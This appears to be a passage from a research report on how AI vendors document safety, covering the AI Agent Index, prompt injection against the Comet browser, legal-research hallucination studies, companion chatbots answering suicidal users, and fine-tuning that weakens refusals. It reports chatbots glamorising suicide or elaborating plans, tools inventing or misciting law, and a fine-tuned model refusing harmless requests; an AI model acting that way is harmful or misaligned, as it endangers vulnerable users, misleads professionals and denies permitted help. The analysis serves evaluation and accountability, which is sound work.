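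Staufer and colleagues credit four agents with their own system card, which is a published report of how that particular system was tested and what the testers found. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count is generous. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry takes its evaluations from the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card includes a section on misuse of agents. Elsewhere, Staufer and colleagues name only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards.

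### Companies that train models and companies that rent them

The AI Agent Index combines upstream and downstream companies in most of its totals. Staufer and colleagues write that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own proprietary models, while most of the other agents rely mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. By that division, 15 of the index's 30 agents come from upstream companies and 15 from downstream ones.

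| | Agents from companies running their own models | Agents from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 15 |
| Chat products | 10 | 2 |
| Browser products | 3 | 2 |
| Enterprise products | 2 | 11 |
| Agent-specific system cards | 4 | 0 |
| Third-party testing that the index counts as documented | 3 | 0 |

No company in the downstream half of the index has published a system card for its agent. These companies may disclose less because they rent their models, or because of the kind of product they sell. Eleven of the 15 downstream agents are enterprise products, which businesses use to automate their own work, compared with two of the 15 agents from companies with their own models. Across the index, 66% of safety fields are blank for enterprise products, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

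Google's entries suggest that the kind of product affects how much a company discloses. Google trains its own models and reports on them at length, but the AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry lists built-in guardrails and no risk evaluation, safety results or third-party testing. The Index's *Glean Agents* entry shows the same gaps for Glean, a workplace-search company without a frontier model, whose customers can add guardrails against malicious instructions. Training a model doesn't guarantee openness. The two agents with the least safety information, one field in eight, were Kimi OK Computer, from the Chinese model developer Moonshot AI, and Manus, which belongs to the downstream half.

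The distinction between the two columns is also not clear-cut. Writer, whose Action Agent is in the right-hand column, trained its own model, Palmyra X5, on data described in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. Salesforce appears to have moved in the other direction. The *Agentforce Agents* entry in the 2024 AI Agent Index lists Salesforce's proprietary models, while the 2025 edition lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Moving either company to the other column would not change the finding on system cards, since neither has one.

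### Perplexity Comet and HubSpot Breeze

Perplexity, an AI search company, released the web browser Comet in July 2025. A user can ask Comet's agent to order groceries or sort email, and the agent works through web pages without stopping for approval. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

The AI Agent Index's entry on the browser *Comet* records safeguards against prompt injection, a program for reporting security flaws, and compliance with data security and privacy standards. The researchers found no safety framework, internal test results, third-party tests or sandboxing, and they couldn't determine which model the browser used. Without the model's name, a buyer can't look up what its developer reported about it, and so can't check any claim that the browser inherits the model's safety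 properties.

Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of how the company tested its own browser, Comet, or of how often attacks succeeded. A buyer who read only Perplexity's material could not tell how well its defenses worked. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Comet was vulnerable to instructions hidden in web pages.

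HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service. Its customers make Breeze agents by filling in templates, and the software picks an OpenAI model automatically. By default, an agent needs approval before it acts, but agents that start automatically when a record changes can run without approval. Agents mostly have access to the customer's own databases and business tools, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

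At the end of 2025, HubSpot's documents mentioned PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools, and a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a system) by the firm PacketLabs. These claims are more specific than most vendors', because a buyer could ask PacketLabs or HubSpot for the test report. But HubSpot didn't publish the test's method or results. Staufer and colleagues also report that HubSpot leaves the guardrails for an individual agent largely to the customer who sets it up.

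### Safety as compliance, or as somebody else's test

HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, a page on the company's trust site, lists 14 agents, from one that answers customers to one that analyzes lost sales. Under "Security Controls," the page lists the same three documents for every agent: a risk-management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and a checklist and a top-ten list of risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The page does not claim that HubSpot tested each agent against all ten risks, though a reader could easily assume so. Two of the controls that HubSpot describes for its customer-service agent correspond only to the same item on the top-ten list: the model supplier retains no data, and nobody uses customers' data to train third-party models.

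A business that puts client records into an AI product has good reason to want both controls, but neither affects whether the agent will invent a refund policy or insult a customer.

Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry lists six attestations, including SOC 2 (an auditor's report on how a company protects data and systems) and ISO 27001 (a standard for managing information security). It also lists guardrails that customers can configure, but records "None found" for risk evaluation, internal safety results and third-party testing.

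Companies behind 25 of the 30 agents claim at least one compliance standard, but only five agents come with any internal safety results. Four of the five agents without a documented standard are Chinese, so at least 14 of the 15 downstream agents have one. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this gap between compliance claims and safety results if buyers ask for recognized certificates and seldom ask how a product behaves. The same gap would be expected if business customers worried most about data theft, and the index alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

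Enterprise vendors publish little about how their agents behave. Customers configure their own agents, so a vendor's test results may not apply to them. That is a good reason not to publish a single safety score, but it does not explain the absence of any results. HubSpot, for example, could test its 14 named agents in their standard configuration and publish the results with the settings.

Other companies point to the model's developer. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the language model and disclosing little about the agent built on it. He objects that an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also determine how it behaves. For example, a developer may have shown that its model refuses a stranger's request for personal information, but never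 tested it with access to a client database and permission to send email.

Unlike downstream companies, OpenAI controls both the model and the product for ChatGPT Agent. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry refers to a system card that describes training against prompt injection and harmful tasks. A company that rents its model could still publish tests of its finished product, but the downstream entries include no such tests.

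Staufer and colleagues call the overall pattern "a weaker form of 'safety washing'", in which companies publish reassuring frameworks but release evidence selectively. The qualifier "weaker" is necessary because the index shows that evidence is missing from public view, which can happen without a company making a false statement.

### The language of safety in chatbot companies' documents

Moreno and Aaronson (2025), in *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, looked for gaps between principles and practice at the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by examining company websites and technical documents and questioning the chatbots. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) summarizes the results. On their websites, only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or something similar,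 and none of the four companies explained how such principles shaped its chatbot or who was accountable for harm. In technical documents from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, concepts of responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words.

The website findings are the most useful, because a company that states a principle should be able to explain how it affects the product and name someone responsible. The word count is much weaker evidence, because a report could give refusal rates for thousands of dangerous requests without using any responsible AI terms, or use them on every page without including any results.

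The chatbots gave vague or evasive answers about fairness, inclusivity and democratic values. These answers don't show that the principles played no part in the chatbots' training, although the university's summary takes them as a sign of this. A language model has no reliable record of how its developer trained it, and a developer may train it to be noncommittal on contested subjects. A fluent answer about fairness would have been equally poor evidence that the training was fair.

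De, Lima and Zou (2026) study how generative AI companies shape the meaning of "safety" in their public texts. That meaning matters a great deal to a buyer because, as HubSpot's controls show, a company can keep every promise about data without promising anything about behavior. Like Moreno and Aaronson, though, De, Lima and Zou mostly study upstream developers. Those companies employ large safety teams and face pressure to report on their models, so what they disclose is a poor guide to what a twelve-person vendor discloses.

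### What silence and detail can mean

A company can test its product thoroughly and publish nothing. Details of a guardrail could help people evade it, contracts with customers or testers may forbid publication, and a small company may not want to pay someone to turn its test logs into a readable report. Some companies disclose results only to customers. According to the AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry, Microsoft reports that it red-teamed Microsoft 365 Copilot as a model and as a finished application, and that it hires outsiders to run penetration tests. Its public page omits the findings and directs readers to a separate portal.

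The index's rules can also make a company appear to disclose less than it does, because Staufer and colleagues recorded evidence about each agent and left out general information about the company. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing under an international reporting scheme, describes how the company evaluates risks across its business, and Salesforce says that its latest report on trusted AI adds detail on ethics review and testing. Neither would count as evidence about Agentforce unless it reported tests of Agentforce. The rule is sensible because a buyer needs to know about the product, but it means that an agent can be marked "none found" even when the company has published general information about its safety practices.

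A simple calculation shows how little silence proves. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of vendors do the testing. One in five of those publishes results, and none of the others does. If a vendor has published nothing, the chance that it tests is

(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.32 / 0.92 ≈ 35%.

The buyer's estimate that the vendor tests has barely moved from 40%. If four in five vendors that test published, the same silence would lower it to about 12%. Blanks in the index would therefore be much more informative if publication were normal. At present, they reflect companies' openness more than their testing.

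A full document is better evidence than a general claim such as "We conduct extensive red-teaming", which is hard to contradict, mainly because it gives other people details to check. If a report names the testers, the date, the product version and the number of successful attacks, a former employee, the testing firm or another team that repeats the attacks could contradict it. Even so, a full document can describe work that nobody did, or that staff did on an earlier version of the product.

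### Checking one document against another

Outsiders can find some false or incomplete statements by comparing a company's public documents with each other. Mobile app developers, for example, publish a privacy policy and also supply a short label for the app store stating what data the app collects. In 2026, researchers compared apps' policies with their labels. If the two conflict, at least one must be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Both may still be wrong when they agree, because the same company wrote them, so other researchers compare policies with the data that apps actually send.

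Besides its trust page, an application company may publish product manuals, a list of model suppliers, job advertisements, reports to voluntary schemes and, if it is listed on a stock exchange, statements to investors. A researcher could extract the same facts from each: which models the product uses, who tests it, how often, and whether a guardrail is on by default. Microsoft, for example, publishes an "application card" for Microsoft 365 Copilot that describes the safety checks around the model, and a reader could compare it with the product's sales page.

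For Agentforce, the index lists "None found" under internal safety evaluations, but Salesforce has elsewhere reported testing its agents with over 8,000 adversarial inputs before launch. The researchers may have missed that statement, or may not have regarded a count of inputs without results as an evaluation. Either way, a buyer can ask Salesforce how many of the inputs succeeded and on what configuration. Conflicts can also appear within a single document, as on the page where SchoolAI claims rigorous red-teaming but shows that its red team is unfilled.

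Documents may also disagree because the product changed between them. The two editions of the index list different models for Agentforce, and both may have been correct when written. Any comparison therefore has to match documents by date and product version as well as by subject.

### Measuring copied wording

Comparing documents across companies could show whether vendors copy safety language without adopting the practice. This first requires a dated archive of trust pages. The AI Agent Index archived every web source it linked, which provides a baseline for 30 agents at the end of 2025, and public web archives hold older copies of many pages. These copies show only approximately when a company changed its wording. If a page lacks the term "red-teamed" in a March copy and has it in a July copy, the company added the term between those dates.

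A researcher would next measure how similar the texts are. One common method breaks each text into overlapping strings of words and divides the number of strings that two texts share by the number of different strings in both:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The invented phrases "red-teamed by experts and protected by multi-layered guardrails" and "tested by experts and protected by multi-layered guardrails" each contain six three-word strings. They share five of these and have seven different ones between them, so *J* = 5/7, or about 0.71. The score suggests a common origin, but somebody still has to read the results, because the only word that differs names the method.

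Two companies' pages can be very similar without either having copied the other. HubSpot's trust page is labeled "Powered by PromptArmor," so another company's software supplies at least part of it, and two clients of the same supplier could have nearly identical pages. Companies that follow the same NIST framework will also share its terms. A researcher could give more weight to rare phrases and shared mistakes, and could compare the same companies' pages on an unrelated subject, such as refunds, to see how much their wording normally overlaps.

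The last step is to estimate when the practice began. Evidence might include the first job advertisement or employee profile that mentions red-teaming, the first published test result, or a testing firm's announcement of a contract. The order of events then helps to distinguish between the explanations that organizational theory offers.

| Order of events | Likely explanation | What else could produce it |
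|---|---|---|
| Staff or test results appear, then the wording | The company is describing work it does | It hired the staff for other work |
| The wording appears, then staff or results | The company announced an aim and acted on it | A customer later demanded proof |
| The wording appears soon after a prominent rival's, and no trace of practice follows | The company copied the language alone | It does the work privately |
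| Many companies add the wording in the same month | A new law or a large buyer's questionnaire | A shared supplier changed its template |

The method would be least reliable for small vendors. An engineer may spend two days a month attacking the product to test it without having a job title that shows this, and a founder may do the same work without hiring anyone. The method would wrongly count such companies as having copied the safety language without doing the work. Interviews or test logs from even a small random sample of companies would help a researcher estimate how often that happens.

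The sample would also need companies that never adopted the wording. If those companies hired red-teaming staff just as often, the wording would not be evidence of the practice, even if many companies that adopted it later hired testers. The comparison would also provide data to estimate the likelihood ratio, which the earlier calculations had to assume.

Neither Staufer and colleagues nor Moreno and Aaronson attempted this measurement. The index's archived pages would be a starting point, but its downstream half contains only 15 agents from 14 companies, nearly all of them large or well known. A useful study would need at least two or three years of archived pages from each of several hundred application companies, including many small ones.

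## Tests of whether products behave as advertised

Outsiders can check an outcome claim with a black-box test, which uses only a product's inputs and outputs. Researchers have run such tests on legal research tools that vendors advertised as avoiding hallucinations, and on companion chatbots whose operators describe safeguards for suicidal users.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both launched AI research assistants in late 2023, after courts began to punish lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) collects the vendors' assurances. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters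 bought, said its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these companies' tools in spring 2024. All three tools look up information before answering, as Fin does, which the vendors call retrieval-augmented generation. Westlaw's tool appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would make Thomson Reuters a downstream company for that product.

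Vendors used the word "hallucination" in several ways, so Magesh and colleagues first had to define it. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant any plausible but false response. The researchers count a response as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claims. An accurate response is correct and cites valid authority for its main points. A response is incomplete if the tool refuses to answer, does not address the question or gives correct information without citing anything.

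Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool named a real case that a different judge had decided. This error wouldn't count as a hallucination if the term covered only invented cases, because the citation led to a genuine document. The researchers point out that by this standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be hallucination-free.

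The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers preregistered the study on March 22, 2024. They filed the questions before running them, so they couldn't pick questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into the product by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

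| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and between six and seven for Westlaw's, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Answer length explains part of it. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same rate of errors per word, its hallucination rate would have been roughly 26%. Length would then account for a little over half of the gap.

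GPT-4 on its own hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, which supports the vendors' weaker claim that retrieval reduces errors. But the comparison somewhat favors the vendors, because GPT-4 had no documents to consult and the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also declined more questions than GPT-4, and were not significantly more reliable than it on the questions they did answer.

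### The dispute over the legal study

The May 2024 version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of guides and templates. It did not test Westlaw's main research tool. LawNext, a legal technology site, reported that critics thought the comparison with Lexis+ AI was unfair. The researchers also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" and used it against the company, but the executive was talking about the Westlaw tool. One question featured in the draft wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise, but Westlaw's tool corrected it when Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked the same question.

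Thomson Reuters complained, correctly, that the researchers had used the product for something it was not meant to do. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran the same questions on that tool in late May. LawNext reported that its hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI, which was a worse result for Thomson Reuters than the first comparison.

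LexisNexis's chief product officer told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, and that a new version released in late April fixed many of the problems. LexisNexis's *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) adds that the company had promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Read this way, the promise holds if each link leads to a real document, even if the answer misdescribes it. Magesh and colleagues accept that the claim may be true in that narrow sense. But a lawyer who took "hallucination-free" to describe the answers would have been misled on about one question in six.

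LLRX quotes LexisNexis as promising "100% hallucination-free," but LexisNexis wrote "100% authority-backed" in the matching sentence of its reply. The second phrase is easier to defend because it describes where the citations lead.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions difficult, and they do not present 17% or 33% as the hallucination rate a law firm would see in everyday use. A few failures are enough to refute the claim that a tool avoids hallucinations, however unusual the questions. But "nearly zero" is a claim about frequency, so a fair test needs questions like the ones customers ask, and only the vendors know what those are. The vendors could have published their internal results and the questions behind them, but LLRX quotes a legal blog's complaint that they disputed the study's method and kept their data private.

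The rates are out of date because the study, as LLRX notes, covers neither the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025 nor LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, in *U.S. v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief does not show how often the tool fails, and the lawyer was at fault for not checking it. But a promise about linked citations would not cover errors of this kind.

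### Companion chatbots and suicidal users

A lawyer can correct a wrong answer about bankruptcy deadlines before filing anything, but a user who tells a companion chatbot about a plan to die may have no one else there to catch a bad reply. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRROR-Eval, a test for this situation. Five of the six researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the sixth works at the AI safety organization FAR.AI.

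The researchers wrote six fictional users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, with histories based partly on a Singaporean study of suicides. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one who had settled on a method or time. A language model played the user in 20-turn conversations with the real product, through the same interface customers use. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of user, version and product configuration, for a total of 960.

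A second language model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as presenting suicide as beautiful, shaming the user, taking the place of professional care or helping with a plan. It also checked for seven kinds of protective behavior, including referral to a crisis service. One reply could fall into several categories.

| Product | Harmful behaviors per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
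|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 15.1 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation and the general chatbots 5.0. Both averages depend on which chatbots were included. Three of the four companion configurations are characters on one platform, and one of those is designed to be a bully, although the "Best Friend" character did almost as badly. Among the general chatbots, Grok did as badly as the companion app Replika and accounts for more than half of the group's total. Without Grok, the group's average would be about 2.7.

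Grok's developer trained its own model, so Grok's result also means that the table does not divide neatly into safe upstream developers and careless downstream companies. Character.AI may have trained its own model too, since Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) describes the model behind its characters as proprietary. Liao and colleagues name the default model during their test, PipQueak 2, but don't say who trained it. MIRROR-Eval is therefore better evidence about companion products than about companies that rent models.

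Recognizing a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of conversations and still produced five or more harmful behaviors in most of them. In one, it told the simulated widow that her wish to die was honest and declined to suggest a doctor. The companion apps often replied without judgment but referred users to a crisis service in only 5.4% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. When users had a suicide plan, the rates were 17.9% and 96.7%.

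### What the companion companies had promised

Character.AI has described its main safeguard as a pop-up that directs users to a prevention hotline. In a statement that Futurism quotes, the company said that certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would trigger it. In the 2024 statement in Axios, the company made a weaker promise, to respond "in certain cases" where it detects such language, so a conversation with no pop-up does not contradict that statement. Character.AI's rules were easier to check. They had forbidden the glorification of suicide since at least October 2023, but Futurism's reporters found characters on the platform that glamorized it.

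Replika tells new users that the app is not a replacement for therapy and that they should not use it in a crisis. Users who tap its "Get Help" button and choose "I am in crisis" see a warning and the number of a US suicide hotline. The button can work as described while Replika still responds dangerously in conversation, because a distressed person has to leave the conversation to use it. 404 Media has reported that Replika also sends a hotline link to users who seem suicidal. But in one MIRROR-Eval conversation, a widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika answered as though wishing her a good night, without referring her to any help.

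The test is not an exact check of these statements. Character.AI's statements were made well before the conversations, which Liao and colleagues analyzed between May and July 2026, and Replika's is undated. The graders also scored the chatbots' replies, so a pop-up or button outside the chat may not have counted as a referral. Liao and colleagues mention one conversation that Character.AI's filter interrupted, at turn 18. By then the user had been describing a plan for most of the conversation, and the character kept elaborating it in the next turn.

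Age limits are another complication, because two of the six simulated users were 13 and 17. Replika is for adults, and Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reported that Character.AI had decided to end open-ended chat for users under 18. Removing the two minors would not help the companion apps, however. Their average over the four adult users is about 15.6, slightly higher than the average over all six.

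Other companies have made claims that an outsider could test more directly. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires them to publish details of that protocol. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* promises that when its chatbot Pi detects suicidal content, it will immediately acknowledge the user's distress and direct the user to local help. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* goes further, saying that the company scans every user message in real time and that, when it detects self-harm content, the system either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. A tester could send 500 messages expressing suicidal thoughts and count how often the system does neither.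 CHAI could still argue that its scanner had not detected the content in those cases, so companies should also publish how many such messages their scanners miss.

### How far to trust simulated users and AI graders

MIRROR-Eval uses language models both to play the user and to grade the conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the grading scheme and mostly agreed with them, but their review did not cover the grades GPT-5.4 gave. GPT-5.4 might also be lenient toward GPT-5.5, which comes from the same developer. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large for modest grading errors to reverse, but the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is less certain.

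*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), a separate study of Replika, allows a partial comparison. The researchers created nine simulated users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and a clinical psychologist helped choose the descriptions. Each user had a paid Replika account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and spent 40 exchanges getting acquainted before raising anything risky. The researchers collected 1,674 message-and-reply pairs, and an AI grader classed 15.2% of the replies as harmful.

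Replika's harmful replies were concentrated in certain subjects. It gave harmful replies in 62.5% of exchanges about making up for eating and 56.2% of those about using alcohol or drugs to cope with trauma, but gave none in the scenario where a depressed user was actively considering suicide. Its most common failure was agreeing with the user. When a simulated user said they intended to do something dangerous and Replika supported or echoed it, 72% of its replies were harmful.

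Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies from Replika about active suicidal thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with MIRROR-Eval, where Replika averaged 18 harmful behaviors per conversation once the user had a plan. Sample size may be part of the explanation. Juneja and Lomidze's percentages are consistent with 32 exchanges about active suicidal thoughts, and a product that fails 9% of the time could plausibly get through 32 exchanges without a failure. The studies also differ in their users, grading schemes and accounts, and perhaps in the version of Replika. Both found that Character.AI did worse than Replika. In Juneja and Lomidze's test, 35.7% of Character.AI's replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate.

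Juneja and Lomidze checked their grader by labeling 250 exchanges themselves, and its labels matched theirs on 86.8%. But if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a grader that labeled every reply harmless would have scored about 85%. It would be more useful to know how many harmful replies the grader identified and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

A simpler method is to use an app and compare it with its advertising. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) did this with Replika and four other companion apps in November 2025. It recorded seven false and 18 misleading statements or displays, including claims that characters had "infinite" memory. It did not test how the apps respond to a crisis, but it quotes Replika's app-store description, which offers to improve users' mental well-being. A person in distress might download the app for that reason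 and only then learn that it is not for use in a crisis.

### How many answers a low error rate requires

Companies sometimes publish their own tests. October Health's *Risk of Harm Detection* (2026) reports that Luna, the company's chatbot, met preset criteria on 99 of 100 messages scripted as if from people who might be at risk. October Health is clearly a downstream company, since its earlier report (February 2026) names Google's Gemini as the model and OpenAI's moderation service as the first filter. The company is also more open than most vendors about how it did the test.

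The details of the test make the 99% pass rate less convincing. The filter intercepted 29 messages, and the testing software automatically passed the filter's standard emergency response. Luna itself answered the other 71 and failed one, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6.5% at the 95% confidence level. Each test was also a single scripted message, so the result is little evidence of how Luna would handle a conversation that grows more dangerous over 20 turns.

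Much lower error rates need much larger tests. As the earlier discussion of "hallucination-free" explained, *n* answers without an error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. Suppose a company claims fewer than one error in 100,000 answers, the rate at issue in a Texas case described later. To support the claim, it needs

3/*n* ≤ 1/100,000, so *n* ≥ 300,000.

The company needs 300,000 checked answers if the checkers find no errors, about 474,000 if they find one, and about 630,000 if they find two. At five minutes per answer, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's work. Magesh and colleagues graded about 800 answers in total.

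A truthful company could easily fail this test. If its real error rate were one in 200,000, half the rate it claimed, it would have only a 22% chance of giving 300,000 answers without an error. To have a 75% chance of passing, it would need a real error rate of about one in a million.

The checkers' mistakes also limit how low an error rate a test can establish. If they wrongly marked one good answer in 1,000 as an error, they would report about 300 errors in 300,000 answers from a perfect product. If they missed a fifth of the real errors, the company would need 375,000 answers instead of 300,000. The graders in the legal study disagreed on about one answer in seven, so before claiming one error in 100,000, the company would need a definition of error that graders could apply far more consistently. The answers must also be independent, because ten conversations with the same simulated widow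 are weaker evidence about users in general than conversations with ten different people.

Refuting such a claim takes much less work. If a product makes an error in one answer out of 100, a tester who checks 300 typical answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the company's claimed rate were correct, that chance would be only 0.3%. A customer can therefore cast serious doubt on an extreme claim in a few days, while the company would need a large, well-funded study to establish it. A company that has done such a study has good reason to mention it, so a buyer should ask how many answers were checked to produce any very low rate.

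### From behavior back to the company's work

These tests show whether a product behaved as claimed on particular questions at a particular time. Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change during the study. They also warn that testers have to send their questions to the vendor, which can then fix those failures without making the product more reliable. October Health's February and September reports both describe 100 messages, of which the filter caught 29. This suggests that the company reused the same set. The longer a company works with one set of test messages, the less a good score on that set indicates how the product will handle new ones.

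Even a sound result is weak evidence of the company's own work, since the vendor may simply have chosen a good model. Suppose 80% of the vendors that red-team would pass a crisis test, along with 60% of those that don't. If 40% of vendors red-team, a pass raises the probability that a particular vendor does so only to

(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 47%.

A failed test also leaves the cause unclear. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the companion apps failed because of system prompts, training, product design or something else. Character.AI's characters could have scored the same even if the company had red-teamed them thoroughly and ignored the findings. The cause matters for judging whether the company did the work it advertised, though it makes no difference to a user in danger. Researchers use other kinds of tests to look for traces of the work itself,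 for instance by identifying which model a product is running.

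## Tests of whether the advertised model or method is present

A vendor's claim that its assistant is "built on an aligned model" depends on the assistant running on that model and on the model still behaving as it did when its developer tested it. A vendor can be honest about which model it uses and still have changed that model's behavior by training it further.

### How fine-tuning weakens an inherited claim

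Some upstream developers let customers fine-tune a model for their own task by uploading examples. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the developer does not repeat its expensive safety training afterward, and so implicitly assumes that the model will still refuse what it refused before.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can undermine its safety training, a result that *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) and many other papers build on. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes two experiments from 2024. In one, training Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on grade-school math problems weakened its safety. In the other, researchers looked for the harmless examples that did the most damage and found that they tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics. An application company's training data may look similar, since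 help articles often contain numbered steps.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in the new examples more probable. If none of those answers is a refusal, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why so little training can be enough to weaken refusals. Safety training appears to act mainly on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, and on a small share of the weights. A model may also revert toward behavior from its original training, which used far more data. Screening the new examples for toxic content does not prevent the loss of refusals, because harmless examples can also cause it and they pass the screen.

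Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026, *Safety Direction Adapter*) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, where an application company might find them. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how often it did not comply with harmful requests. Eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family averaged 50.9, compared with 55.8 for the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. One of the eight was Meta's base model, which had not had that training. Excluding it reduces the average gap from 4.9 points to 3.1.

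Four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, showed no average loss, but the average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Fine-tuned model | Purpose or data | Change in safety score | Change in score for answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Harmful examples | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Guardrail | +0.5 | −23.0 |
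| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The programming model's safety fell five times as much as that of the model trained on harmful examples. The tool-calling model became much safer by this measure, but it also refused many more harmless requests, so part of its gain may come from refusing indiscriminately. Among larger models, the average safety score rose by 1.4 points for four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.3 points for four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B.

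These figures are rough, because the three language models that graded the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models, so their averages do not show how often fine-tuning damages safety in general. The results do show that a company can't use the purpose of its fine-tuning to predict the damage, or rely on a safety note on a model's public page instead of testing.

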